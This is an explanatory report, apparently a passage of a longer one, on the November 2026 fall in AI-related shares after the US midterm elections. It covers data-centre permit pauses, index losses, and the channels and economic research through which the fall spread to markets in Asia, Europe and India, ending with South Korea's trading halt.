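# How the November 2026 AI sell-off spread from New York to Asia, Europe and India

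## What happened on Wall Street on 5 November 2026

The AI sell-off of November 2026 was a steep fall in the prices of shares whose value depends on artificial intelligence. It began in New York in the week of the US midterm elections. On Tuesday 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress and several state governorships, and some of the new governors had promised to stop or pause data centre construction. On Thursday 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index of nearly all the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 5.5%, its worst day in nineteen months. Prices in Asia and Europe fell on Friday, by amounts that varied widely between markets, before US chip stocks recovered part of their losses.

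### Who builds AI data centres, and who sells to them

The AI buildout is the construction and equipping of data centres, which hold the many thousands of specialised chips that large AI models run on. Data centres need cooling and a great deal of electricity. In August 2026 the Swiss bank UBS forecast that US investment in AI computing could reach about 3% of national output by 2027, according to Sina Finance's *瑞银：美国AI数据中心建设不会停摆* (2026). A change in the pace of the buildout therefore matters well beyond the technology industry.

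Hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet that run the largest cloud data centres, lead the spending. According to Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, they fund it with cash from their businesses, bonds and private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. Data centres that companies had built for themselves made up 48% of US capacity in operation in June 2026. Specialist developers and neoclouds build others. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that buy AI chips, often with borrowed money, and rent them out over the cloud. Hyperscalers are among their main customers.

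These companies' spending is revenue for their suppliers. Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) sell chips, Vertiv sells cooling and power equipment, GE Vernova makes turbines, and generators such as Vistra and Constellation Energy sell electricity. Reuters' *Factbox-Companies most exposed to potential US data-center curbs after blue sweep* (2026) sorts listed companies by whether they stood to lose or gain from a slowdown. Power generators, neoclouds and developers with sites in Texas stood to lose, while hyperscalers stood to gain. A company that already owns data centres keeps more of its cash when building slows, and its existing capacity becomes more valuable if rivals struggle to add capacity.

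### From the election to the sell-off

Americans voted on Tuesday 3 November. According to *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States* (Stock and Thornton, 2026), the newly elected governors of Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas had campaigned on stopping or pausing data-centre construction statewide. The winners in New York and Oregon had pledged to extend existing pauses. Voters had also approved, or looked set to approve, 46 local ballot measures that hinder development, including at least 17 outright bans on large data centres.

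Wall Street at first rallied after the midterm election. On Wednesday the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, rose 1,569 points, or 3%, its best post-midterm day in 44 years. The S&P 500, which covers about 500 large companies, gained 1.6%. In *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, Gioino (2026) attributed the gains to an 8% drop in the oil price and to hopes that divided government would mean steadier policy.

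Although the indices rose, shares in companies that sell to data centres were already falling. Vistra lost 14% that Wednesday, Vertiv 13% and Nvidia 3%. Amazon and Microsoft rose, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026), as did Meta and Alphabet. Investors were betting that new restrictions would free cash the hyperscalers would otherwise have spent on buildings. This split between suppliers and their customers closely fits fears of a construction slowdown.

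Asian exchanges had fallen overnight, and on Thursday New York stocks lost more than $2 trillion in market value within an hour of the opening. The day's closing figures come from Kageyama (2026), *Asian benchmarks decline after AI worries send Wall Street tumbling*, except those for the Nasdaq 100 and the chip index, which come from *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*, a CNN report carried by KSL.

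| Index | What it covers | Change on 5 November | Worst day since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 30 large US companies | -3.4%, to 51,523.06 | April 2025 |
| S&P 500 | About 500 large US companies | -4.4%, to 7,353.73 | April 2025 |
| Nasdaq Composite | Nearly all shares listed on Nasdaq | -5.5%, to 24,315.00 | April 2025 |
| Nasdaq 100 | Nasdaq's largest non-financial companies | -6.4% | March 2020 |
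| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Large chip companies listed in the US | -12.3% | Early 2020 |

Indexes with more exposure to the AI buildout fell further. Nvidia lost 9.3% and, because of its size, pulled the S&P 500 down more than any other company. AMD lost 17.3%. CoreWeave fell 9.8% and Nebius about 15%, while the data-centre operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each dropped more than 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The hyperscalers also fell this time, but much less, with Amazon and Alphabet each losing 2.2% and Microsoft 3.6%. All eleven sectors of the S&P 500 closed lower.

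Investors moved into government bonds, which raised bond prices and so lowered yields. The yield on the ten-year US Treasury bond slipped from 4.90% to 4.84%. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing, jumped by roughly 70%.

The Nasdaq Composite ended the day 11.9% below its record close of 6 October. That put it in a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. The index had already lost almost 7% by Wednesday's close, so more than half of the decline came before Thursday. That earlier loss also came before the election results, since the index rose 1.4% on the Wednesday after the vote.

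### How much value disappeared

On 5 and 6 November, news outlets around the world reported several totals for the losses, which do not all measure the same thing. Each is the sum, across companies, of the fall in share price multiplied by the number of shares, so it represents lost market value rather than money that anybody paid out.

The most common figure for the loss is $2.5 trillion. A Reuters report in The Straits Times gave that figure for the Nasdaq 100. KSL gave it for the Nasdaq Composite, but its headline referred to "the stock market". Stock and Thornton, writing for Bloomberg, reported a loss of $2.3 trillion for the Nasdaq 100.

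The Composite contains every company in the Nasdaq 100 and a few thousand more. If both had lost $2.5 trillion, the other companies together would have lost almost nothing, which is unlikely on a day when every sector fell. The figures are consistent if the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.3 trillion and the Composite lost $2.5 trillion. The percentage falls then imply that the Nasdaq 100 companies were worth about $36 trillion beforehand and the others about $9 trillion, and that the others lost roughly 2%. This check is rough because the indices do not weight companies exactly by market value, but it favours the Bloomberg and CNN figures over the Reuters one. Neither total covers the whole US market, because many large companies list their shares on the New York Stock Exchange.

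Gioino used the larger figure, $3 trillion, for losses across US stocks in general on Thursday afternoon, before trading ended. The S&P 500 was then down by nearly 4% and closed 4.4% lower, so the final loss was probably somewhat bigger. The totals overlap heavily, so adding them would double-count losses.

### Texas and the other states

Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, told Reuters that a slowdown of the buildout was the theme likely to stick, especially with Democrats winning so many governorships. Texas mattered most. Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that states where Democrats could restrict data centres held about 45% of planned US capacity, and that Texas alone held about 25%.

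Texas's governor-elect, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, did little to reassure investors. She told CNN on Thursday that "we need to stop what we are doing with data centers" until the state has laws to protect its residents (Reuters, *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens from data centers*, 2026). She also wanted communities to have a say in whether and how data centres operate near them.

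She had already called for a ban on new approvals in July, according to Bickerton (2026), *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk's plans*. She wanted laws that would end subsidies for data centres and make developers prove that households would not pay more for electricity or water. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor she defeated, had also ordered a pause in September, when he told the state's environmental regulator to issue no more permits to data-centre projects until audits of their power and water use were complete.

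The Texas result changed how long a freeze might last more than whether there would be one. Two days before the vote, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) estimated in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip and data-centre industries, that a Hinojosa win would add five to nine months. Permits might have resumed around December under Abbott, but under Hinojosa they would wait for the legislature, which sits from 12 January to 31 May 2027, and perhaps for new rules to take effect late that summer.

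Such a delay would have little effect on 2027, because roughly three-quarters of the capacity due that year in the 20 largest states was already under construction. It would mainly affect 2028, when the firm expected 62.2 gigawatts of new US capacity, most of it not yet begun and close to 30% of it in Texas. (Analysts measure data centres by the electrical power they can draw.) Nomura, a Japanese bank, made the same distinction between the two years in a note on 4 November. EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026) adds that Hinojosa's moratorium would reportedly exempt projects under construction.

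### What "at risk" meant

The estimate investors heard most on 5 November came from UBS, whose analysts said construction pauses could put around 30% of the US capacity additions expected in 2028 at risk. That would be about 19 gigawatts, based on SemiAnalysis's forecast for that year. Other estimates were larger. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reported an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk after the election.

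These figures measure the capacity planned in places where a pause could affect it. Estimates of how much would be delayed are far smaller. Morgan Stanley expected about five gigawatts to slip into 2029 and called the fall in AI shares excessive, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimated that a new Texas pause would probably delay about three gigawatts, since only 16% of the capacity it expected still needed approval. It also found that most of the winning candidates had campaigned on making data centres pay their grid costs. Abbott lifted his own permit pause on 17 November.

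Investors did not have those estimates on the 5th, but a delay of that size after the Texas result could not by itself justify a 12% fall in the value of the chip industry. Five gigawatts is about 8% of one year's American additions, and a chip that Nvidia sells in 2029 instead of 2028 still brings in revenue. Either investors feared much longer and wider restrictions than analysts later forecast, or they were also selling for other reasons.

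A federal law to halt data-centre construction had poor prospects whoever ran the committees in Congress. President Trump's administration has treated data-centre expansion as a national priority, and Congress can override his veto only with two-thirds of both houses. But the veto cannot stop a governor from halting permits or a county from voting for a ban, so the governorships alarmed developers more than the Senate did. Keith Lerner, chief investment officer at Truist Advisory Services, thought the week's swings were a knee-jerk reaction and a poor guide to how technology shares would do under a Democratic Congress.

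### Debt and doubt

AI shares were weak well before the election. Thursday's fall was the Nasdaq Composite's fifth of more than 500 points since mid-October, and the election does not explain the earlier four.

Borrowing costs were part of the reason for the sell-off. The ten-year Treasury yield, which sets a floor under what companies pay to borrow, had climbed above 5.30% in October. Hyperscalers can fund much of their building from profits, but a neocloud that borrows to buy chips has to keep finding lenders. Shares in CoreWeave, a neocloud, had fallen 76% from their June 2025 peak by the close on 5 November.

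The clearest sign of strain was in CoreWeave's credit default swaps. These work like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower fails to pay. On 5 November the fee for five years' cover on CoreWeave's debt reached a record 1,267.9 basis points, or about $1.27 million a year to protect $10 million of bonds. If lenders get back 40% of their money after a default, as traders commonly assume, that fee implies a chance of default of roughly one in five each year. Investors probably expected a lower chance than that, because sellers also charge for bearing the risk.

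High borrowing costs explain why neoclouds were fragile. They explain Thursday's sell-off less well, because Treasury yields had been falling since election night and fell again that day. A political shock could make this existing weakness urgent, because a company with debts to service cannot easily wait a year for a permit.

There were also doubts about whether the spending would ever pay off. Nvidia's shares had gained roughly 239%, 171% and 39% in the three previous years, and critics had long called AI stocks a bubble. Companies that disappointed investors fell sharply. Qualcomm, for example, missed analysts' estimates on Wednesday and lost 9.5% the next day. But weak results cannot explain why AMD fell the most of the big chipmakers on Thursday. AP's *US stocks rally toward their best day in 3 months* (2026) reported its shares up 3.4% on Wednesday morning, after a quarterly profit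 much stronger than analysts expected. Investors must have been marking down AMD's future sales rather than its last quarter.

Forced selling may have widened the damage. Reuters' *Wall Street stocks in relief rally after heavy AI-related selloff* (2026) mentions margin calls, which are demands from brokers that clients who bought shares with borrowed money put up more cash. Clients who cannot pay have to sell, often whatever is easiest to sell, so shares in sound companies can fall along with those in weak ones. This could help explain why Amazon and Alphabet rose on Wednesday on the prospect of a slower buildout, then fell on Thursday on the same prospect. Investors may also have changed their minds about how a slowdown would affect the hyperscalers, as KSL suggested.

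The market analyst Ed Yardeni, however, told CNN, "We want a slowdown in the AI buildout." He thought the pace of construction was frenzied and speculative, and would rather the bubble deflate now than burst later.

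## How a fall in New York reaches other stock markets

When a Japanese share falls the day after a US sell-off, it is because some of its owners want or need to sell and buyers will no longer pay the previous day's price. Economists call this a spillover, a price move in one market that results from a move in another. On 6 November the US fall could spread abroad through customers shared by companies in different countries, through selling by investors who had lost money, and through currencies. Trading hours determined when the fall affected each market.

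### Trading hours

Stock exchanges open and close in sequence around the world. The timetable below lists their regular trading hours in Greenwich Mean Time (GMT), which was five hours ahead of New York that week.

| Time (GMT) | Event | US trading that investors there had already seen |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 5 November, 21:00 | New York closes | |
| Friday 6 November, 00:00 | Tokyo and Seoul open | All of Thursday's fall |
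| 03:45 | Mumbai opens | All of Thursday's fall |
| 06:30 | Tokyo and Seoul close | Nothing new since they opened |
| 08:00 | London opens | All of Thursday's fall, including two hours of it before London closed on Thursday |
| About 10:00 | Mumbai closes | Nothing new since it opened |
| 14:30 | New York opens | |
| 16:30 | London closes | Two hours of Friday's rebound |
| 21:00 | New York closes | |
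| Monday 9 November, 00:00 | Tokyo and Seoul open | All of Friday's session |

Tokyo and Seoul had closed on Thursday eight hours before New York opened, so they could not react to any of the US fall until they reopened at midnight GMT. Reuters' *Asia stocks crumble after AI rout rocks US markets* (2026), published at 00:37, reported that Asia's technology-heavy markets had already fallen. Kageyama reported that the Nikkei 225, Japan's main index, lost more than 6% soon after the opening and was down 5.7% at midday. A sudden drop at the opening with little further decline is roughly what one would expect of a market catching up with New York, whereas a fall that deepened hour by hour would suggest fresh selling.

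Asian stock markets missed Friday's US recovery because they had already closed. Reuters reported that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was up 4% late that morning in New York, more than ten hours after Tokyo and Seoul had closed for the weekend. Investors could still bet on a higher opening through Japanese and Korean index futures, which trade at night, but share prices could not adjust until Monday. Friday's closing prices in Tokyo and Seoul were therefore set after the whole US fall but before the rebound.

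The London market was open for the first two hours of Thursday's fall in New York and the first two hours of Friday's rebound. So London looks calmer than Tokyo if only Friday's returns are compared, even if investors in both cities had the same opinions.

The sequence also makes cause and effect hard to separate. Von Furstenberg and Jeon (1989) pointed out that when news matters equally to several markets, they still appear to react one after another, because some are shut when it breaks. This can look just like one market blindly copying another. During the US election, for example, Tokyo and Seoul opened on Wednesday 4 November as polls were closing in several eastern states, so investors in both cities could trade on the results many hours before the New York exchanges opened. Asian chipmakers and suppliers of data-centre equipment fell on both Wednesday and Thursday, according to AsiaOne's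 *Asia stocks crumble after AI rout rocks US markets* (2026). They were reacting to the election as well as to Wall Street, and Thursday's fall in New York came after theirs.

Economists have found a similar sequence in volatility, the size of price swings in either direction. Hassan (2006) describes a "meteor shower" hypothesis, in which volatility in one market passes to distant markets that open hours later, and a "heat wave" hypothesis, in which it returns to the same market the next day. Hassan tested Asian indices and found that volatility passed between them slowly from 1991 to 1993 and much faster after the Asian financial crisis later that decade.

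### Shared customers

If a US developer postpones a data centre because it was refused a permit in Texas, it won't need memory chips, servers or cooling equipment for the site this year, and a supplier in Seoul can lose business. Investors then lower their forecasts of suppliers' profits, and the shares fall. This can happen to suppliers in several countries even if they do no business with one another. *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* (Rigobon, 2016), a research review published by the European Central Bank, describes the general case, in which two countries that trade only with a third both suffer when demand in the third country drops.

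US hyperscalers are very large customers of Asian chip suppliers. State Street's *Why Asia may be the biggest winner of the global AI boom* cites projections that five hyperscalers would spend $697 billion in 2026 and $873 billion in 2027. It adds that South Korean firms have a near-monopoly in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms in some chipmaking chemicals and equipment. State Street manages funds for investors and has an interest in the optimistic title, but the hyperscalers and these suppliers do depend on each other. During the boom, Semafor's *Demand for AI chips powers Asian stocks* noted that Asia's three most valuable companies were all chipmakers, and that some investors preferred them to US technology companies because they were already making money from AI. Much of that money came from the US companies' spending.

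If a $100 million order arrives a year late and investors discount future income at 10% a year, the order is worth about $91 million today, a loss of 9%. If 8% of a supplier's orders for one year are delayed this way, in line with Morgan Stanley's estimate of the delays, the supplier loses about 0.7% of the value of that year's orders. That loss is far smaller than the price falls of 6 November.

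The loss grows if customers cancel, and also because chip factories cost almost as much to run half-empty as full. A chipmaker with sales of 100 and fixed costs of 50 makes a profit of 50. If sales drop by 10% and costs stay the same, profit drops by 20%. Memory makers also charge more for every chip during a shortage, so even a modest fall in demand can lower prices and reduce their income from customers who haven't delayed any orders.

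If shared customers were the main channel, companies that sell more to data centres should see larger share-price falls, whatever country they are in. Shares in a Japanese equipment maker should fall about as much as those of a Korean or American one with similar customers, while shares in a Japanese supermarket chain should barely move. Companies should later report postponed orders.

There is some historical support for the idea that trade determines which stock markets follow others down. NBER's *Trade Links Move Stock Markets* summarises work by the economists Kristin Forbes and Menzie Chinn on why falls in the largest economies' markets spread to some countries but not others. In the first half of 2002, US shares dropped 17% amid accounting scandals, terrorist threats and weak growth. Finland's market fell 30% and Mexico's 11%, but South Korea's gained more than 10%. In November 2026,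 South Korea's market was among the worst hit. A country's sensitivity to Wall Street can therefore change, and it can depend a good deal on what the bad news is about.

### Forced and precautionary selling

Investors who own shares in several markets can also connect them, even when the companies do no business with each other. Suppose an investor has put $100 of their own money and $100 of borrowed money into US chip stocks. If the shares fall 12.3%, about as much as the chip index did on 5 November, the $200 holding shrinks to $175.40. The investor still owes $100, so their own stake is $75.40, or 43% of the holding. If the broker requires 50%, the investor must find more cash or sell $24.60 of shares to repay part of the loan. They can sell shares other than the ones that fell, and while New York is shut, selling shares in Seoul or Tokyo may be the quickest way to raise cash.

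Funds that have not borrowed may also sell. Some cut their holdings when markets become more volatile, to keep their total risk the same. A fund that sized its holdings in inverse proportion to the VIX would have had to cut them by about 41% on 5 November, when the index jumped by roughly 70% (1/1.7 ≈ 0.59). Few funds follow so crude a rule, but many have limits that also lead them to sell when volatility rises.

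Withdrawals by savers spread the selling further. If a global fund keeps 3% of its money in Indian shares and savers withdraw $1 billion, the fund sells about $30 million of Indian shares to stay at 3%, whatever its managers think of India.

Rigobon groups these mechanisms under a "financial view" of how shocks travel. In the common-lender version, a bank that loses money in one country cuts its lending to another, as Japanese banks did during the Asian crisis of 1997. Economists developed the margin-call theories largely to explain how Russia's default in 1998 hurt unrelated markets.

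When selling is forced, shares in sound companies fall with the rest but often recover once the sellers have raised their cash. Statistics on who traded are better evidence than a recovery in prices, and the exchanges in Seoul and Mumbai publish foreign investors' net purchases every day. When foreigners leave a country for good they also sell its currency, so a share index and a currency that fall together suggest withdrawal. Reuters described retail investors and hedge funds as spooked and also reported margin calls, so some of the selling was forced, but it gave no amounts.

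In April 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that emerging markets might face capital outflows after their asset valuations had reached the highest level in more than a decade.

### Currencies and safe assets

Frightened investors move money out of shares and into assets they expect to hold their value, usually government bonds and a few currencies, above all the Swiss franc and the Japanese yen. AsiaOne reported that the dollar slipped against both currencies on the morning of 6 November in Asia, and that bonds looked set to rise. Nick Ferres, chief investment officer at Vantage Point Asset Management in Singapore, thought US Treasuries could "probably rally a lot further".

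The yen rises partly because so many investors borrow it. In a carry trade, an investor borrows in a currency with low interest rates and buys assets that pay more elsewhere. For example, an investor might borrow ¥150 million when a dollar costs ¥150 and put the $1 million into US shares. If the shares fall 5.5%, the investor loses $55,000. If the yen then strengthens to ¥147 to the dollar, repaying the loan takes about $1,020,000, which adds about $20,000 to the loss. To close the trade, the investor sells the shares and buys yen, which lowers share prices and raises the yen slightly, adding to the losses of everyone else in the same trade.

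A stronger yen also hurts Japanese exporters. At ¥150 to the dollar, a company that earns $1 billion in the US reports ¥150 billion at home. At ¥147, it reports ¥147 billion for the same sales. Currency effects can therefore lower the share prices of carmakers and other firms that sell nothing to data centres. Lower US bond yields can raise share prices because they make future profits worth more today, but the ten-year yield fell by only 0.06 percentage points on the 5th.

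The rise of the franc and the yen is fair evidence that fear had spread beyond AI shares. In March 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, had described a rising franc as a hallmark of global "risk-off" episodes, when investors flee risk. The dollar is a less reliable sign. It often rises in a crisis, and it did on 20 November, later in the same rout, according to AsiaOne's *Asian shares head for worst week since 2020 as AI rout deepens* (2026). But it fell on 6 November, when the worry was about US policy, which may be why investors looked for safety elsewhere. Foreign investors were also warier of the dollar than they used to be. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025) noted that they had been buying more protection against its weakening. Foreign holders of US shares who lacked this protection lost money on both the shares and the currency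 on 6 November.

### From share prices to an index

A market's headline number depends on what its index contains. The return on an index is the sum, over all its shares, of each share's weight multiplied by its return:

index return = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here w is a share's weight at the previous close, as a fraction of the index, and r is its return for the day. Suppose chipmakers fall 10% everywhere and all other shares fall 1%. Chipmakers make up 42% of one index and 5% of another.

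| Weight of chipmakers | Chipmakers' contribution | Other shares' contribution | Index return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0.42 × -10% = -4.20% | 0.58 × -1% = -0.58% | -4.78% |
| 5% | 0.05 × -10% = -0.50% | 0.95 × -1% = -0.95% | -1.45% |

The first index falls more than three times as far as the second, even though investors treat every company the same. The larger weight is realistic, since in May 2026 Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix made up a record 42.2% of South Korea's Kospi, and the chipmaker TSMC made up more than 40% of Taiwan's market, according to Crux Investor, a website for investors.

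The same formula can show how much the other shares fell. If the index with 5% in chipmakers had fallen 5% instead, and chipmakers still lost 10%, the other shares must have lost 4.7% on average. Lost chip orders would be unlikely to explain a fall that large, so one would look for forced selling, a currency move or a local problem.

Most indices weight companies by market value, but the Nikkei 225 weights them by share price, so a company with a high share price can move it more than a larger company with a low one. The "technology" label is a poor guide to AI exposure. BIS's *Tech stock performance around the globe* (2025) concluded that advances in AI do not fully explain why technology shares have diverged between countries. It found that earnings prospects, regulation and business models also mattered for large US and Chinese firms.

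### Why traders copy foreign prices

Investors may also sell simply because New York fell, which can be reasonable because the fall may reflect information they lack. King and Wadhwani (1990), in *Transmission of Volatility between Stock Markets*, tried to explain why almost every stock market fell in October 1987 even though economic conditions differed so much between countries. In their model, traders try to infer from foreign prices what people in other markets know that they don't.

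If New York falls 5%, a trader in Tokyo cannot tell exactly how much of the fall reflects news that matters for Japan, since some of it may be purely American. If about half of a typical New York move has mattered for Japan in the past, the sensible response is to mark Japanese shares down by 2.5%. But if margin calls had pushed New York 2 percentage points too low, the trader would not see this, and Tokyo would fall 1 point too much. A mistake in one market would then have passed to another through people who are behaving rationally, which King and Wadhwani call contagion.

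They used hourly prices from New York, Tokyo and London over eight months around the 1987 crash. The working-paper version, *Transmission of Volatility between Stock Markets* (1989), reports that the links between the markets grew stronger as volatility rose. If that also held in November 2026, Asian traders would have given New York's fall more weight than usual on the day when it was most likely to contain an error.

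### Telling contagion from ordinary spillover

This report uses "contagion" only for a spillover stronger than the usual links between two markets would produce. If Korean shares always fall when US chip stocks do, another such fall on 6 November is an ordinary spillover, however large. Showing contagion requires evidence that the link became stronger.

The usual measure of the link between two markets is the correlation of their returns, which runs from -1 to 1. At 1 the returns move in perfect step, and at 0 they have no linear relation. Researchers used to compare correlations in calm months with those in a crisis, and took a significant rise as evidence of contagion. One such study found that the average correlation between twelve large markets rose from 0.23 before the 1987 crash to 0.39 afterwards.

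*No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (Forbes and Rigobon, 2002) showed that this comparison is biased, because the correlation rises when US returns become more volatile, even if the link between the markets stays the same. Suppose that in calm times US news adds 0.24 units to the variance of Tokyo's returns (variance is the square of the typical swing), while Japanese news adds 1 unit. US news then accounts for 0.24 of 1.24 units, or 19%. The correlation is the square root of that share, which is 0.44. If the variance of US returns quadruples and Tokyo responds to each US move as before, US news adds 0.96 of 1.96 units, or 49%, and the correlation rises to 0.70.

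Their correction reverses this effect:

adjusted correlation = r / √(1 + d(1 - r²))

In this formula r is the correlation measured during the crisis and d is the proportional rise in the variance of the market where the trouble began. With r = 0.7 and d = 3, a quadrupling of the variance, the sum goes as follows:

- 1 - r² = 1 - 0.49 = 0.51
- 1 + 3 × 0.51 = 2.53, whose square root is about 1.59
- 0.7 / 1.59 = 0.44

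A researcher should therefore compare 0.44, instead of 0.7, with the correlation in normal times. The VIX gives a rough idea of d for 5 November. A 70% rise in expected swings multiplies expected variance by 1.7², or 2.89, so d would be about 1.9. A measured correlation of 0.7 would then fall to 0.5 after the adjustment.

The correction overturned much of the earlier evidence. In the working paper behind the article, Forbes and Rigobon (1999) examined the Hong Kong crash of October 1997 and its effect on 27 other markets. They averaged returns over two days because the exchanges trade at different hours, and compared the month after the crash with the whole period since January 1996. They found contagion in 15 countries before the correction and only in Italy after it. In the Netherlands, a typical case, the correlation with Hong Kong appeared to rise from 0.35 over the whole period to 0.74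 in the crisis, but the adjusted crisis figure was only 0.40. They also found virtually no contagion after the US crash of 1987 or Mexico's devaluation of 1994.

### Objections to the test

The formula assumes that trouble runs one way, from the source to the other market, and that no unobserved shock hits both. The events of November 2026 strain these assumptions, because Asian chip stocks fell before New York did on Thursday and the election affected both markets directly. Forbes and Rigobon acknowledged the problem but thought, based on preliminary work, that it mattered little in the crises they studied.

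Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia (2005), in *Some Contagion, some Interdependence*, objected to how the test treats local news. If some of the extra turbulence in Hong Kong came from events that mattered only there, it should have weakened Hong Kong's correlation with other markets, so a steady correlation could hide a stronger link. In 16 of the 17 countries they studied, standard tests found only interdependence. Using assumptions about local shocks that they considered more plausible, they found contagion in at least five. The objection also applies to 5 November, because some of what drove US shares that day, such as the prospects of Texan power companies, had little to do with Asia.

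Dungey and Zhumabekova (2001), in *Testing for contagion using correlations*, warned that a short crisis usually supplies too few observations for the test to detect much. The number needed can be estimated with the version of the test in Dungey and Yalama (2010). Suppose the calm correlation, measured over 250 trading days, is 0.30 and the adjusted crisis correlation is 0.44. With ten days of crisis data, the test statistic is about 0.4, far below the 1.65 needed for significance. The crisis would have to last about 180 trading days, more than eight months, for that difference to be significant. With only ten days, the adjusted correlation would have to exceed 0.73. The formula cannot be used with three days of data or fewer, so it cannot test for contagion on a single Friday.

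Correlation may also be the wrong measure. Fry-McKibbin, Hsiao and Martin (2017) designed tests for other kinds of link, such as links between the size of the swings in one market and the direction of returns in another. Using daily Eurozone share returns from 2005 to 2014, they found contagion that tests based on correlation may miss.

Rigobon later came to doubt the distinction between spillover and contagion. In his 2016 review he called it "tenuous", because it depends on which links a researcher includes. A researcher whose model includes trade but leaves out shared lenders will count the lenders' effect as contagion. Rigobon accepted that "shift-contagion", in which a link strengthens during a crisis, is a clear enough idea, but he found no single technique that measures it satisfactorily.

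For a single day in November 2026, it is more useful to compare companies. If share prices fell in proportion to each company's sales to data centres, ordinary spillover is enough to explain the falls. The best sign of contagion would be large falls in companies with no such sales, no currency losses and no bad news of their own.

### What official institutions had estimated

Three weeks before the US election, the IMF had named a fall in AI shares as a leading danger, alongside rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) were especially concerned about circular financing, in which AI companies invest in or lend to their own customers. The IMF reviewed 14 such deals since 2023 and found about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion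 of promised revenue, or about 68 cents of funding for every dollar promised. If a customer runs into trouble, the AI company that funded it loses expected revenue and the value of its investment at the same time.

A US fall can also spread through this financing. The IMF warned in its October stability report that an AI correction could reach global markets through financing links between companies and through investors' holdings, according to a Chinese account of the report, 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026). Vamvakidis and Wu add that pension funds and insurers increasingly rely on the same asset managers, which makes many of them more likely to sell at once.

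These warnings describe the channels well, but Vamvakidis and Wu don't estimate how far share prices in Seoul, London or Mumbai would fall for each 10% drop in US AI shares. Their numbers concern banks. In the IMF's adverse scenario, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. That scenario covers a general crisis, and a sharp fall in share prices need not cause one if shareholders have borrowed little.

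## South Korea's chipmakers and the trading halt

The Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell 5.28% on Thursday 5 November and 6.02% on Friday, losing 11% in two days. Three minutes after Friday's opening, it was down more than 8%, and the Korea Exchange stopped trading in the index's shares for 20 minutes.

The Kospi lost about 300 points on Thursday, nearly half of its 624-point two-day loss, before New York opened for its worst day. SK Hynix, one of South Korea's two big chipmakers, was down 10% that afternoon, according to EconoTimes' *Trading Curbs Hit South Korean Indexes as KOSPI Falls 5.6%* (2026). Park (2026), in *KOSPI barely holds 5000, fails to regain momentum*, put the index's loss for the whole week at more than 11%. Thursday and Friday account for nearly all of that, so the Kospi cannot have moved far in the first half of the week, even though Asian chipmakers tumbled on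 Wednesday.

### From the opening to the close

In premarket trading on Friday, Samsung Electronics, the other big chipmaker, fell by as much as 13% and SK Hynix by 15.3% (Choi, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix slide 10% as AI data center fears spread*). Yet the Kospi opened only 2.24% lower. This may be partly because an index uses the previous day's price for any share that has not yet traded. The index caught up within minutes.

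| Time in Seoul | Event | Kospi | Change from Thursday's close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Opening | 5,263.26 | -2.24% |
| Just after the opening | Day's low | 4,911.28 | -8.78% |
| 09:03 | Trading halt begins | 4,923.47 | -8.55% |
| 09:34 | Exchange suspends program selling | | |
| About 11:00 | | 5,055.15 | -6.1% |
| Around midday | | 4,985.99 | -7.4% |
| 15:30 | Close | 5,059.69 | -6.02% |

김 (2026) gives the day's low in *‘검은 금요일’ 맞은 코스피…6% 넘게 급락해 5000피 ‘턱걸이’*, Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) gives the level during the halt, and Kageyama gives the midday level. The index had not traded below 5,000 since 6 February. It ended the day 3% above its low, and its first close below 5,000 came on 17 November, according to Lee (2026), in *KOSPI tumbles below 5,000 for 1st time in 9 months*.

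### How the two brakes work

South Korea's circuit breaker, the rule that halts trading across a whole market, has three stages, which apply when the index is 8%, 15% and 20% below its previous close. The 8% fall must last a minute before the exchange acts. On 6 November the three thresholds were about 4,953, 4,576 and 4,307 points. The index fell below the first but never came near the second.

At either of the first two stages, all trading in the market's shares stops for 20 minutes. The exchange then collects orders for ten minutes without filling them, completes all the trades it can at a single price for each share, and resumes normal trading. This gives buyers time to respond and prevents a few hurried orders from setting the price. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 6 pct, trigger consecutive trading halts* (2026) sets out these rules. They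 apply to the whole market, unlike India's "lower circuits", which apply to single shares.

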